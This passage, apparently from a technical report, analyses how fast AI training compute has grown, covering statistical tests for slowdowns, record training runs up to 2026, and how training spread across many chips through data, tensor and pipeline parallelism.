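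Neither interpretation is complete. An increase in doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months cannot by itself produce an average of 5.7 months. Excluding the very large models shrinks the drop between the two lines from a factor of 20 to about 5, but estimated growth over the whole period is still slower than in either half. The division into two groups is also partly subjective, because the researchers picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match. Other thresholds changed the results only modestly, with the doubling time of the large group ranging from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

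The AlphaGo game-playing systems greatly increased OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the growth rate because they came at the end of its data series. An unusually high point near the end of a series makes the fitted line steeper, while one near the middle mostly raises the whole line. Across the seven very large systems from September 2015 to December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.0 months.

By 2024, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were near the middle of the period covered by the data. When Epoch AI fitted one line to frontier models from 2010 to May 2024, growth was 5.26x per year with the two systems and 5.30x without them. They still strongly affect fits that begin or end near 2017, including the tests for a slowdown in the next section.

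### How the end date changes the slope

Changing only the end date can change the estimated doubling time. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Compute had therefore grown 450,000-fold in the almost eight years from AlexNet to GPT-3, compared with 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. This lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 months to 4.9, without any curve fitting or changes to the estimates for earlier models.

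Fitted lines move as well. In each pair of rows below, the start date and the rule for choosing models stay the same.

| Sample | End date | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems from September 2012 | December 2017 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| | February 2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Frontier models from 2010 | June 2020 | 6.9x | 4.3 months |
| | May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
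| Notable models from 2010 | June 2020 | 3.2x | 7.2 months |
| | May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |

The first pair comes from the 2022 study and the other two from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. In June 2020, the same database gave growth rates of 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. By May 2024, four more years of data had raised the notable estimate and lowered the frontier one, bringing them much closer together.

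The later estimates fall outside the earlier 90% confidence intervals. For frontier models up to June 2020, the interval was 5.9x to 8.0x, and the later estimate was 5.3x. For notable models, the interval was 2.7x to 3.8x, and the later estimate was 4.1x.

The growth rate for notable models probably rose partly because companies, which have much larger budgets, replaced universities as the usual developers. All ten models from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's current list came from universities or research institutes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came from industry and one came from academia. Epoch AI's newer rule that a high training cost can make a model notable may also raise the rate, because it adds expensive recent models that might not otherwise qualify.

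Growth rates also differ by country of origin. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models had grown by about 3x per year since late 2021, compared with 5x per year in the rest of the world since 2018. A worldwide ranking of the largest models can miss this slower growth because few Chinese models are large enough to be included.

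### Conflicting figures for AlphaGo

The explanations above rely on early estimates of how much compute the AlphaGo systems used, but Epoch AI has published conflicting figures for them. Its *Tracking large-scale AI models* describes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, and OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase also implies about 1.5 x 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. But the list of models behind Epoch AI's current growth rate gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 x 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master 3.4 x 10^20.

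Epoch AI does not explain the lower figures where it presents the list. The figures may count only the compute used to train the networks on the results of simulated games, and leave out the games themselves, which took most of these systems' compute. That would be a much narrower definition than OpenAI's.

If the lower figure is right, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, with a doubling time of 5.8 months, almost exactly the later long-run rate. But OpenAI's fast trend does not depend only on the AlphaGo Zero estimate. Google's Neural Machine Translation system, from September 2016, is on the same list at 6.6 x 10^21 FLOP, about 14,000 times AlexNet, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Even if that estimate is three times too high, as it may be for the reasons given in the previous section, the doubling time is still 3.9 months.

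The record for the largest run therefore rose quickly up to 2016 whichever AlphaGo figure is correct, but its growth after that is less certain. If the low figure is correct, no system in the list used more compute than the translation system before 2018, and the doubling time from AlexNet to the end of 2017 becomes 4.6 months. The pause that Lyzhov saw between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 would also disappear, because GPT-3 would have used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, not 1.5 times.

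For growth rates since 2010 the conflict hardly matters, since the systems fall near the middle of the series.

### One database behind most of the figures

The estimates published since 2022 agree fairly well, but they all come from successive versions of one database. Jaime Sevilla said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), that the database began when he and a colleague, Pablo Villalobos, recorded model sizes and training resources from about a hundred important machine-learning papers. Epoch AI took over the database. It now covers more than 3,700 models and is the largest of its kind, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

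Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, relies on Epoch AI's data rather than measuring training compute independently. Its 2025 edition credits Epoch AI with the estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026 and described the increase in training compute only as "several orders of magnitude". The 2026 edition also gives a growth rate of 3.3x per year since 2022, but this is for the combined capacity of the world's AI chips, which also run finished models for users, not for the compute of individual training runs.

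Other researchers have reused the data too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which relates compute growth to the length of tasks AI can complete, cites Sevilla and Roldán's study as the best available data on training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a growth rate of 5x per year for the most compute-intensive models, citing other work for the figure.

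A re-analysis by different authors can still catch some problems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a new line to 47 frontier models from September 2010 to August 2024, using only the estimates that Epoch AI grades as Confident. It finds a doubling time of 5.3 months (95% interval 5.1 to 5.5), or growth of 4.8x per year. This is slightly slower than Epoch AI's 5.3x per year for a similar period, but close enough to suggest that the long-run result does not depend much on the least certain entries. The re-analysis cannot test the estimates for 2025 and 2026, when the leading companies disclosed least.

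OpenAI's 2018 study comes closest to an independent measurement, because Amodei and Hernandez chose their own sample and made their own estimates. But later work drew on it. Sevilla and colleagues followed OpenAI's methods, and Epoch AI still uses some of its numbers, including 4.7 x 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet and 5.3 x 10^17 for a 2013 image-recognition network. The close match between doubling times of 3.4 and 3.7 months for the years up to 2017 is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if two teams had estimated every system separately.

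Many studies share the same entries, so an error in one entry affects all of those studies, and their growth rates will still agree. Comparing the rates shows how much they depend on the period, the sample and the fitting method, but checking the entries requires new information from developers, such as Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026.

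## Has the growth rate changed since 2009?

Training compute began growing much faster around 2010, and its growth among the largest models probably slowed somewhat around 2018. The compute used in the largest known training run has risen much more slowly since early 2025, but the leading companies publish so little that missing data could explain part of this slowdown.

### The speed-up around 2010

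Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before about 2010 and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Annual growth rose from roughly 1.5x to more than 4x. Models that set a new compute record show a similar change. Their doubling time fell from 19.9 months in the period up to 2009 to 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, although the later figure is based on only seven models. A 2019 addendum to OpenAI's analysis, by Sastry and colleagues, used ten older papers and found similarly slow early growth, with compute doubling about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

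The date of the change is harder to settle. The features that made AlexNet stand out had all appeared before its win in 2012, so that win is a less natural starting point than it seems. Researchers had built networks at least as large since the early 2000s. Others had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, one more than AlexNet, and a 2005 paper had argued for training large models on GPUs.

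Starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes its growth rate, because only 7 of the 98 systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected from 2010 onwards date from before 2012. Adding 2010 and 2011 to the earlier period also has little effect, shortening its doubling time from 21.3 months to 19.6.

### How to test for a bend

Later changes are much smaller, so detecting them requires a statistical test. The usual test compares how well the logarithm of compute is fitted by a single straight line and by two lines that meet at a bend. Because a straight line is just a bent line whose two halves have the same slope, the bent line always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone doesn't show that the growth rate changed.

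The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) deals with this by penalising every adjustable number in the formula:

*BIC = k x ln(n) − 2 x ln(L)*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data would be if the fitted line and the scatter around it were correct. The formula with the lower BIC is preferred.

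A bend adds at least two adjustable numbers, the second slope and the date of the bend. With 100 models, those two add a penalty of 9.2 points, and the bend has to reduce the average squared error by about 9% to offset it. With 20 models it has to reduce the error by 26%, so small samples need a much more obvious bend. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) treats a difference of less than 2 points between two scores as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence, and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

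In its 2024 study, Epoch AI compared four shapes for the growth trend: a straight line, a line with a bend, two lines with a jump between them, and a curve that gets steadily steeper. It chose the date of each bend or jump to give the lowest BIC, with at least ten models on either side, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

The test only ranks the shapes being compared, so a gradual slowdown over several years would also make a bent line score better than a straight one. BIC also assumes that the points scatter independently, but a model enters the top ten only by using more compute than earlier ones. The scores for frontier models are therefore probably somewhat more decisive than they should be.

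### The slowdowns of 2018 and 2020

The results depend on which models are in the sample. In the table, a negative BIC difference favours the bend over a straight line.

| Models (to May 2024) | BIC difference | Resamples favouring a bend | Best date for the bend | Growth per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | +6.2 | 42% | December 2018 (November 2013–October 2023) | 5.6x (3.9x to over 100,000x) |
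| Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | −20.9 | 100% | January 2018 (October 2016–August 2019) | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) |
| Ten largest at release, with both AlphaGo systems | −37.9 | 100% | January 2018 (December 2016–January 2018) | 3.3x (2.8x–4.1x) |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 | 23% | September 2019 (June 2018–November 2023) | 6.5x (1.5x to over 11,000x) |
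| Ten largest language models since June 2017 | −14.9 | 98% | June 2020 (April 2019–December 2021) | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) |

The tables in Epoch AI's study label these ranges as 90% intervals, though its text calls some of them 80%.

Notable models show no robust break in growth. On the full dataset, a straight line scores better than a line with one bend. The best-fitting bend would mean faster growth, but its date could fall almost anywhere in a ten-year range. The implausibly high upper limits on growth after the bend come from resamples that place it in late 2023. The second segment then covers only a few months, so a handful of models can give it almost any slope.

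By this test, growth at the frontier slowed, and it did so in every resample, but the size of the slowdown is less clear. Epoch AI prefers an estimate of 4.2x per year after 2018, which excludes the AlphaGo systems. If the trend lines before and after the break don't have to meet, growth after the break is 4.8x per year, with a small drop in level in mid-2018. That version scores only 1.7 points worse, an insignificant difference on Lohn's scale. Slowing from 5.3x, the average for the whole period, to 4.8x would hardly matter to a forecaster, but slowing to 4.2x would leave the largest model after five years with about a third of the compute it would have had at 5.3x.

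The frontier slowdown also passes a second check, cross-validation, but only narrowly. This check fits a line to nine-tenths of the models and measures how badly it predicts the rest. Without the AlphaGo systems, adding a bend to the line reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. For Google DeepMind's largest models, BIC favoured a bend by 26 points but the prediction error went up, and Epoch AI kept the straight line.

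The slowdown among language models is easier to explain, because it came when the largest ones caught up with the rest of the field in training compute. The best-fitting date for the slowdown is June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release. If the fitted trend can include a sudden jump in compute as well as a change in growth rate, growth afterwards is 6.7x a year instead of 5.0x, which is why Epoch AI says that rates of up to 7x a year are consistent with the evidence.

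### Why two Go-playing systems matter so much

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero barely affect a single straight line fitted to the data, but they are right next to the bend in a line with two segments. They raise the point where the two segments meet, which makes the first segment steeper and the second flatter. If both versions of the second segment ended at the same height in May 2024, the one growing 3.3x per year would have to start about four times as high in January 2018 as the one growing 4.2x per year.

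Squaring the errors adds to the effect. A model ten times above the line contributes four times as much to the total error as one about three times above it, so one very large error shifts the fit a long way.

Outliers can also exclude other models from the sample. Sevilla and colleagues counted nine record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 without the two AlphaGo systems but seven with them, because AlphaGo Zero used so much computing power that fewer later models set records. Growth was noticeably slower with the AlphaGo systems included. Without them, the doubling time was 7.5 months, almost the same as the 7.2 months before 2016, so there was almost no slowdown.

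Epoch AI left out the two AlphaGo systems because of their simulated games. That is reasonable for forecasting language models, although reinforcement learning has since made generating training data a large part of language-model training too. But both systems were trained on real chips, so a history of the largest training runs should arguably include them.

The low figure of 3.3x per year depends on fitting a bent line, which forces the later segment to start from a point that the AlphaGo systems have raised. With both systems still included, two lines with a jump between them score about 6 points better than the bent line, and growth after the jump is 4.4x per year. If the much lower compute figures in Epoch AI's current list are correct, neither system was an outlier.

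### Lohn's analysis of 2023

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already found a slowdown after about 2017 in an earlier version of Epoch AI's data. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A trend line with a bend fit these models better than a straight line by 32 BIC points, far beyond the threshold for strong evidence.

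This result is not fully independent of the 2024 result because both analyses use the same database. Lohn's selection rule gives AlphaGo Zero even more influence. Under OpenAI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, the rule excludes every later model trained with less than 1.5 x 10^22 FLOP.

Lohn thought diminishing returns were the likely cause. OpenAI had published a curve relating the compute of its models to their success on a set of programming problems. Lohn converted the compute to dollars, assuming GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and found that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems and a $100 million model about 74%. A trillion-dollar model would reach only 91%, but other developers had already reached 94% by adapting GPT-4. Lohn also pointed to the gaps between OpenAI's flagship models, which had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and to OpenAI's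 statement in June 2023 that it was not training GPT-5.

Later events count against this explanation. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, less than two years after GPT-4, and trained it with about 22 times as much compute. Companies kept paying for larger runs even though each tenfold increase in compute produced a smaller gain on tests like this one, perhaps because small gains on a test can make a big difference to what customers will pay for.

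### The spare-hardware explanation

Epoch AI suggests that the cause was instead a "compute overhang" in the early 2010s, when experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could increase compute quickly by using more of the machines they already had. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to buy and build.

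The timing fits this explanation, since Google's translation system came close to 10^22 FLOP in September 2016, a month before the earliest plausible date for the bend. But the match is weak support, because the explanation was proposed after the date was known. The explanation also resembles the one for language models, where training compute grew fast until it reached the level that hardware and budgets allowed. Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation, and says it lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown.

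Two years earlier, Sevilla and colleagues had listed possible reasons for the slower growth they saw among very large models between 2016 and 2022. One was the chip shortage of 2020–22, when graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their recommended price. The shortage may have delayed some runs, but it started too late to cause a bend in 2018. Another was the difficulty of splitting a network too big for one chip across many chips, which often required a dedicated engineering team. This fits the spare-hardware account well, because the problem only appears once models outgrow ordinary equipment.

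Sevilla and colleagues also mentioned budgets. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but decided that retraining the model would cost too much. Finally, they suggested that companies had trained large models and not published them. This was speculative in 2022, but unpublished models have since become a serious problem for anyone measuring the trend.

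### Record runs from 2020 to 2026

The table lists the main record-setting runs since 2020 that have public estimates. It omits Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, which held the record between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the row above | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 3 x 10^23 | – | published details |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 x 10^25 | 70 | chips and training time, low precision |
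| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5.0 x 10^25 | 2.4 | benchmark scores and hardware details, low precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 x 10^26 | 9 | high precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 5 x 10^26 | 1.1 | outside estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | almost 2 | newspaper figure |

The precision labels come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok-3, was trained with an estimated 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP (low precision) and never held the record. Grok 4 still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data in September 2026, more than a year after its release.

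Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that the final training run of GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-4.5, used less compute than GPT-4.5's. This is an outside inference, not a figure from OpenAI.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that an October 2026 New York Times article on data centres put GPT-6 Astra's training at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, compared with 18 quintillion (1.8 x 10^19) for GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI's description of the hardware makes the figure plausible. The company called this its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems.

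Each of those chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 x 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 9.5 x 10^26 operations in about 110 days, or in around half that time with 8-bit numbers. Both are realistic lengths for a major run. A run of half the length would give half the total, so the calculation can't confirm the newspaper's figure, but it makes a tenfold error in either direction unlikely.

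The record for training compute has grown more slowly since Grok-3. It grew 4.6x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 5.0x per year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, but only about 1.6x per year from Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

The last rate partly reflects its starting point. Grok-3 used nine times as much compute as the previous record holder, so growth measured from that run looks slow, as it did after AlphaGo Zero. Starting from GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra instead gives about 3x per year up to GPT-6 Astra, still slower than the usual estimates of 4x to 5x. Starting from GPT-1 gives about 9x, because that model was tiny even by 2018 standards.

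### A pause, a shift to reinforcement learning, or missing data?

The record for training compute has always risen in jumps. A company needs a new cluster for a much larger run, and the record can stay almost flat until the cluster is ready. Gemini Ultra's record stood for 14 months until Grok-3 used nine times as much compute, and a trend measured just before Grok-3's release would have shown a marked slowdown.

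Competing uses for the chips can lengthen the wait. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the time. He called using about half of them for three months "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast as H100s, so the 100,000 that trained GPT-6 Astra were equal to about 250,000 H100s. By the time OpenAI trained a model of this size, it had better chips and probably many more of them.

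According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI planned to bring 400,000 GPUs online for GPT-6 Astra's successor. That plan suggests a gap between two generations of clusters more than a limit on how large training runs can get.

The rise of reinforcement learning probably explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could improve its models quickly by putting more work into post-training, but didn't yet know how to use a very large amount of compute there productively. Learning how would have taken time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 did use more, about 15 times as much if the newspaper's figure is right. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI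 credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing even while its final training runs got smaller. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. More of the money went to experiments, which training-compute figures leave out. Growth in training compute can therefore pause even when a company's overall use of compute nearly doubles in a year. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is also consistent with developers having found cheaper ways to improve their models than a larger final run.

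Missing data is the hardest possibility to assess. Epoch AI's list contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the latest from around mid-2025. Eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Nine have high-precision estimates, but none of those nine are from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. xAI holds two of the records in the table, perhaps partly because it is relatively open about its hardware, which lets outsiders estimate the compute used in its training runs.

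Undisclosed training runs can only make the true record higher than the known one. If Google trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2025, for example, the apparent slowdown after Grok-3 would be mostly an illusion, although growth from GPT-6 Astra's level would look slower. Google has enough chips for such a run, but that is not evidence that it did one.

Of the three explanations, the shift to reinforcement learning has the best support for OpenAI in 2025, because it accounts for both a smaller GPT-5 and a much larger GPT-6. It doesn't explain why no other company is known to have used far more training compute than Grok-3 did, but a wait for new clusters and a lack of disclosure are both plausible reasons. The tests that found the 2018 slowdown can't yet show whether the growth rate changed again in early 2025. Epoch AI's method needs at least ten models on each side of a change, so it would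 need usable compute estimates for ten later frontier models, and the leading developers have published very few.

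## How did training spread from one chip to hundreds of thousands?

Training runs could grow only as far as engineers could make many chips work on one model at once. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the chips can't work on different steps at the same time and have to share the work of each step. Chip memory, network speed and batch size have all limited how many chips can usefully take part. As researchers found ways around these limits, single runs went from one graphics card in 2009 to more than 100,000 chips in 2026.

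### From one graphics card to 64

Raina and colleagues ran their 2009 experiments on one Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 small cores and 1 GB of memory. It trained networks 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. The card took about 29 minutes to train a network of 45 million parameters on a million examples, while the processor took more than a day.

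The main obstacle was moving data on and off the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. The team therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent it training examples in large blocks. This worked well, but only for networks that fitted in the card's memory.

Google got around the memory limit with ordinary processors. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, software that divides a network among many machines. Each machine calculates its own part and sends results to the machines whose parts connect to it. The largest networks could run efficiently on 32 machines using about 16 cores each, or 512 cores in all. A speech-recognition network with 42 million parameters gained much less, running fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one.

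To use more cores than that, Dean and colleagues trained many copies of the network at once, each on a different share of the data. Each copy sent its gradient, the list of corrections that the backward pass produces for the parameters, to a central store called a parameter server. The server applied each gradient when it arrived, so no copy had to wait for the others, but most copies were working with slightly outdated parameters. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used this approach in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012) to train a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 cores across 1,000 machines.

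AlexNet, from the same year, needed only two graphics cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they used two because the network was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one. They put half the neurons on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers, which kept communication to an acceptable fraction of the computation.

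In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) linked 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 graphics cards that could perform about 10^12 FLOP/s. The network between the servers mattered as much as the cards. A card could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying that 1 GB gradient to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. The team used InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, which carried up to 56 gigabits per second and could copy the gradient in about a seventh of a second.

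With these 64 cards, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days. Three of the servers were enough for a billion-parameter network like the one Google had trained on 1,000 machines. But in 2013, researchers did not yet know how to make use of the largest networks they could build. The best face-detecting neuron in the 11-billion-parameter network classified 86.5% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for a network of 1.8 billion parameters.

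### Splitting the data

Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which many chips hold copies of the same network and share out the examples. In its standard form, each training step goes as follows:

1. Every chip starts with an identical copy of the parameters.
2. The software divides the batch so that each chip gets different examples.
3. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own examples and obtains a gradient.
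4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every chip applies the same averaged correction, so the copies stay identical.

The result is essentially what one chip would get from processing the whole batch, but it comes sooner. Unlike in DistBelief, every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

The exchange in step 4 requires a fast network. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, calculated how fast for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, its gradient is 100 MB. An efficient exchange among *p* servers requires each of them to send

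*2 x (p − 1)/p x size of the gradient*

Each server sends at most twice the gradient's size per step, however many servers take part, so adding servers barely increases the load on each one's connection. For ResNet-50, that is about 200 MB. Servers could send this data during the backward pass, because the gradient for one layer is ready while the chip is still working on the next. The backward pass took about 120 milliseconds, so a server needed roughly 13 gigabits per second to finish sending in that time, or 15 with overheads, and the team's network carried 50 gigabits per second.

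Batch size was a harder limit. A batch of 256 images can't occupy more than 256 chips, and in practice each chip needs a few dozen images to work efficiently. Larger batches allow more chips, but they give the model fewer corrections per pass through the data. Training ResNet-50 for 90 passes through 1.28 million images gives 450,000 corrections with batches of 256 and about 14,000 with batches of 8,192. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) reports that accuracy fell significantly when batches exceeded 1,024 images for AlexNet or 8,192 for ResNet-50.

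Goyal and colleagues increased the batch size to 8,192 images without losing accuracy by changing the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. They raised it in proportion to the batch size, so a batch 32 times as large got a learning rate 32 times as large. When the network changes little over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long has about the same effect. This fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data.

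| Batch size | Learning rate | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | normal | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | normal | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 32 times normal from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | raised gradually to 32 times normal | 23.74% |

The team trained ResNet-50 in one hour on 256 chips, compared with 29 hours on eight. With 32 times as many chips, training was 29 times as fast, an efficiency of about 90%. Training compute didn't change, because the network still processed the same images the same number of times. The error rose again when each training step used more than 8,192 images, and training failed altogether above about 65,000.

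Language models can use much larger batches. The original Transformer processed 25,000 word fragments per step, while DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, used up to 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Above the critical batch size, making the batch larger brings sharply diminishing returns. Research that Epoch AI cites suggests that this critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. A hundred times as much data would then allow a batch about ten times as large, and data parallelism over about ten times as many chips.

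### Time lost to communication

The 90% efficiency of 2017 was hard to repeat. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) studied entries to a competition to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as fast as possible. The fastest entry took less than three minutes, but entries that used several servers could spend more than half their time communicating. For ResNet-50, the share of time spent on communication rose from 17.8% on one server with eight chips to 53% on 16 such servers. Chips within a server had a fast direct link, but the servers were connected at only 25 gigabits per second.

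A faster network helped but didn't solve the problem. In MLPerf, a similar competition, communication took up 71% of the time when training a translation model on 32 servers, even with InfiniBand at 100 gigabits per second. Coleman and colleagues thought Goyal and colleagues had done better than the DAWNBench entrants because their chips were slower and their network was faster. Faster chips finish the arithmetic sooner, so exchanging the same data takes up a larger share of each step.

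Training with large batches also took more compute. With 80 servers instead of one, an MLPerf entry processed images 28 times as fast but needed 82 passes through the data instead of 63, so it reached the target accuracy only 22 times as fast and used about 30% more operations in total. On 24 servers, a Transformer processed data 11 times as fast but needed three times as many passes, so it finished only 3.6 times as fast and used three times as many operations.

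### Splitting the model

Simple data parallelism requires every chip to hold the whole network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB in 16-bit numbers, or 25 times the memory of an 80 GB A100. Gradients and intermediate results take up more memory still. Engineers therefore also split the model across chips, either within layers or between them.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 5, 1, 2 and 1 and adds the results. A single chip would calculate 5 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 17. With two chips, the first can hold the first two neurons and their outgoing connections, and calculate 5 + 2 = 7. The second holds the other two and calculates 6 + 4 = 10. Each chip stores only half of the parameters, and the chips exchange one number each to get 17.

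In a real Transformer, the chips have to exchange large tables of numbers this way four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues found that this works well among the eight chips of one server, which is enough for models of up to about 20 billion parameters. The links between servers are too slow for such frequent exchanges.

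Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different group of layers. The first chip processes a batch and passes its results to the second, as on an assembly line. If the whole batch moved through in one piece, only one chip would be working at a time, so the software cuts it into smaller microbatches. With three chips and four microbatches, A to D, the forward pass looks like this:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 | Time 6 |
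|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | A | B | C | D | idle | idle |
| Chip 2 | idle | A | B | C | D | idle |
| Chip 3 | idle | idle | A | B | C | D |

The backward pass follows the same pattern in the opposite direction. With *p* chips and *m* microbatches, the ratio of idle time to working time is

*(p − 1) / m*

Here the ratio is 2/4, so each chip is idle half as long as it works. With 16 microbatches the ratio would fall to 2/16, but more microbatches usually mean a larger batch, which brings back the limit on batch size. Narayanan and colleagues instead reduced the idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers. With two groups per chip, the idle time halves but the chips have to communicate twice as much. Even with the extra communication, this raised training speed by as much as 10%.

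A large run combines all these methods. Tensor parallelism stays within a server, pipeline parallelism links several servers into one copy of the model, and data parallelism adds more copies. The total number of chips is the number each layer is split over, times the number of pipeline stages, times the number of copies, so a run with 8 chips per layer, 64 stages and 6 copies uses 8 x 64 x 6 = 3,072 chips. A poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report by Meta, describes a fourth method, context parallelism, which splits long texts between chips.

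### Utilisation in documented runs

Utilisation shows how well these methods work in practice. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the usual definition for language models, which is tokens processed per second divided by the number the chips could process at peak speed. An H100, for example, has a 16-bit peak of 989 x 10^12 FLOP/s. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 4.2 x 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chip could process at most about 2,355 tokens per second. If it processes 1,000, utilisation is 42%.

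Some published figures are higher because they count repeated work. To save memory, engineers often have chips discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The recalculation keeps the chips busy but doesn't process any more text. For the chips that trained Google's 2022 language model PaLM, *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a simulator of AI hardware, gives 57.8% of peak with repeated work included and 46.2% without it.

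The table shows the sustained throughput of several documented language-model systems, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| System | Chips | Utilisation | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters, 2019 | 512 V100s | 23% | 15 |
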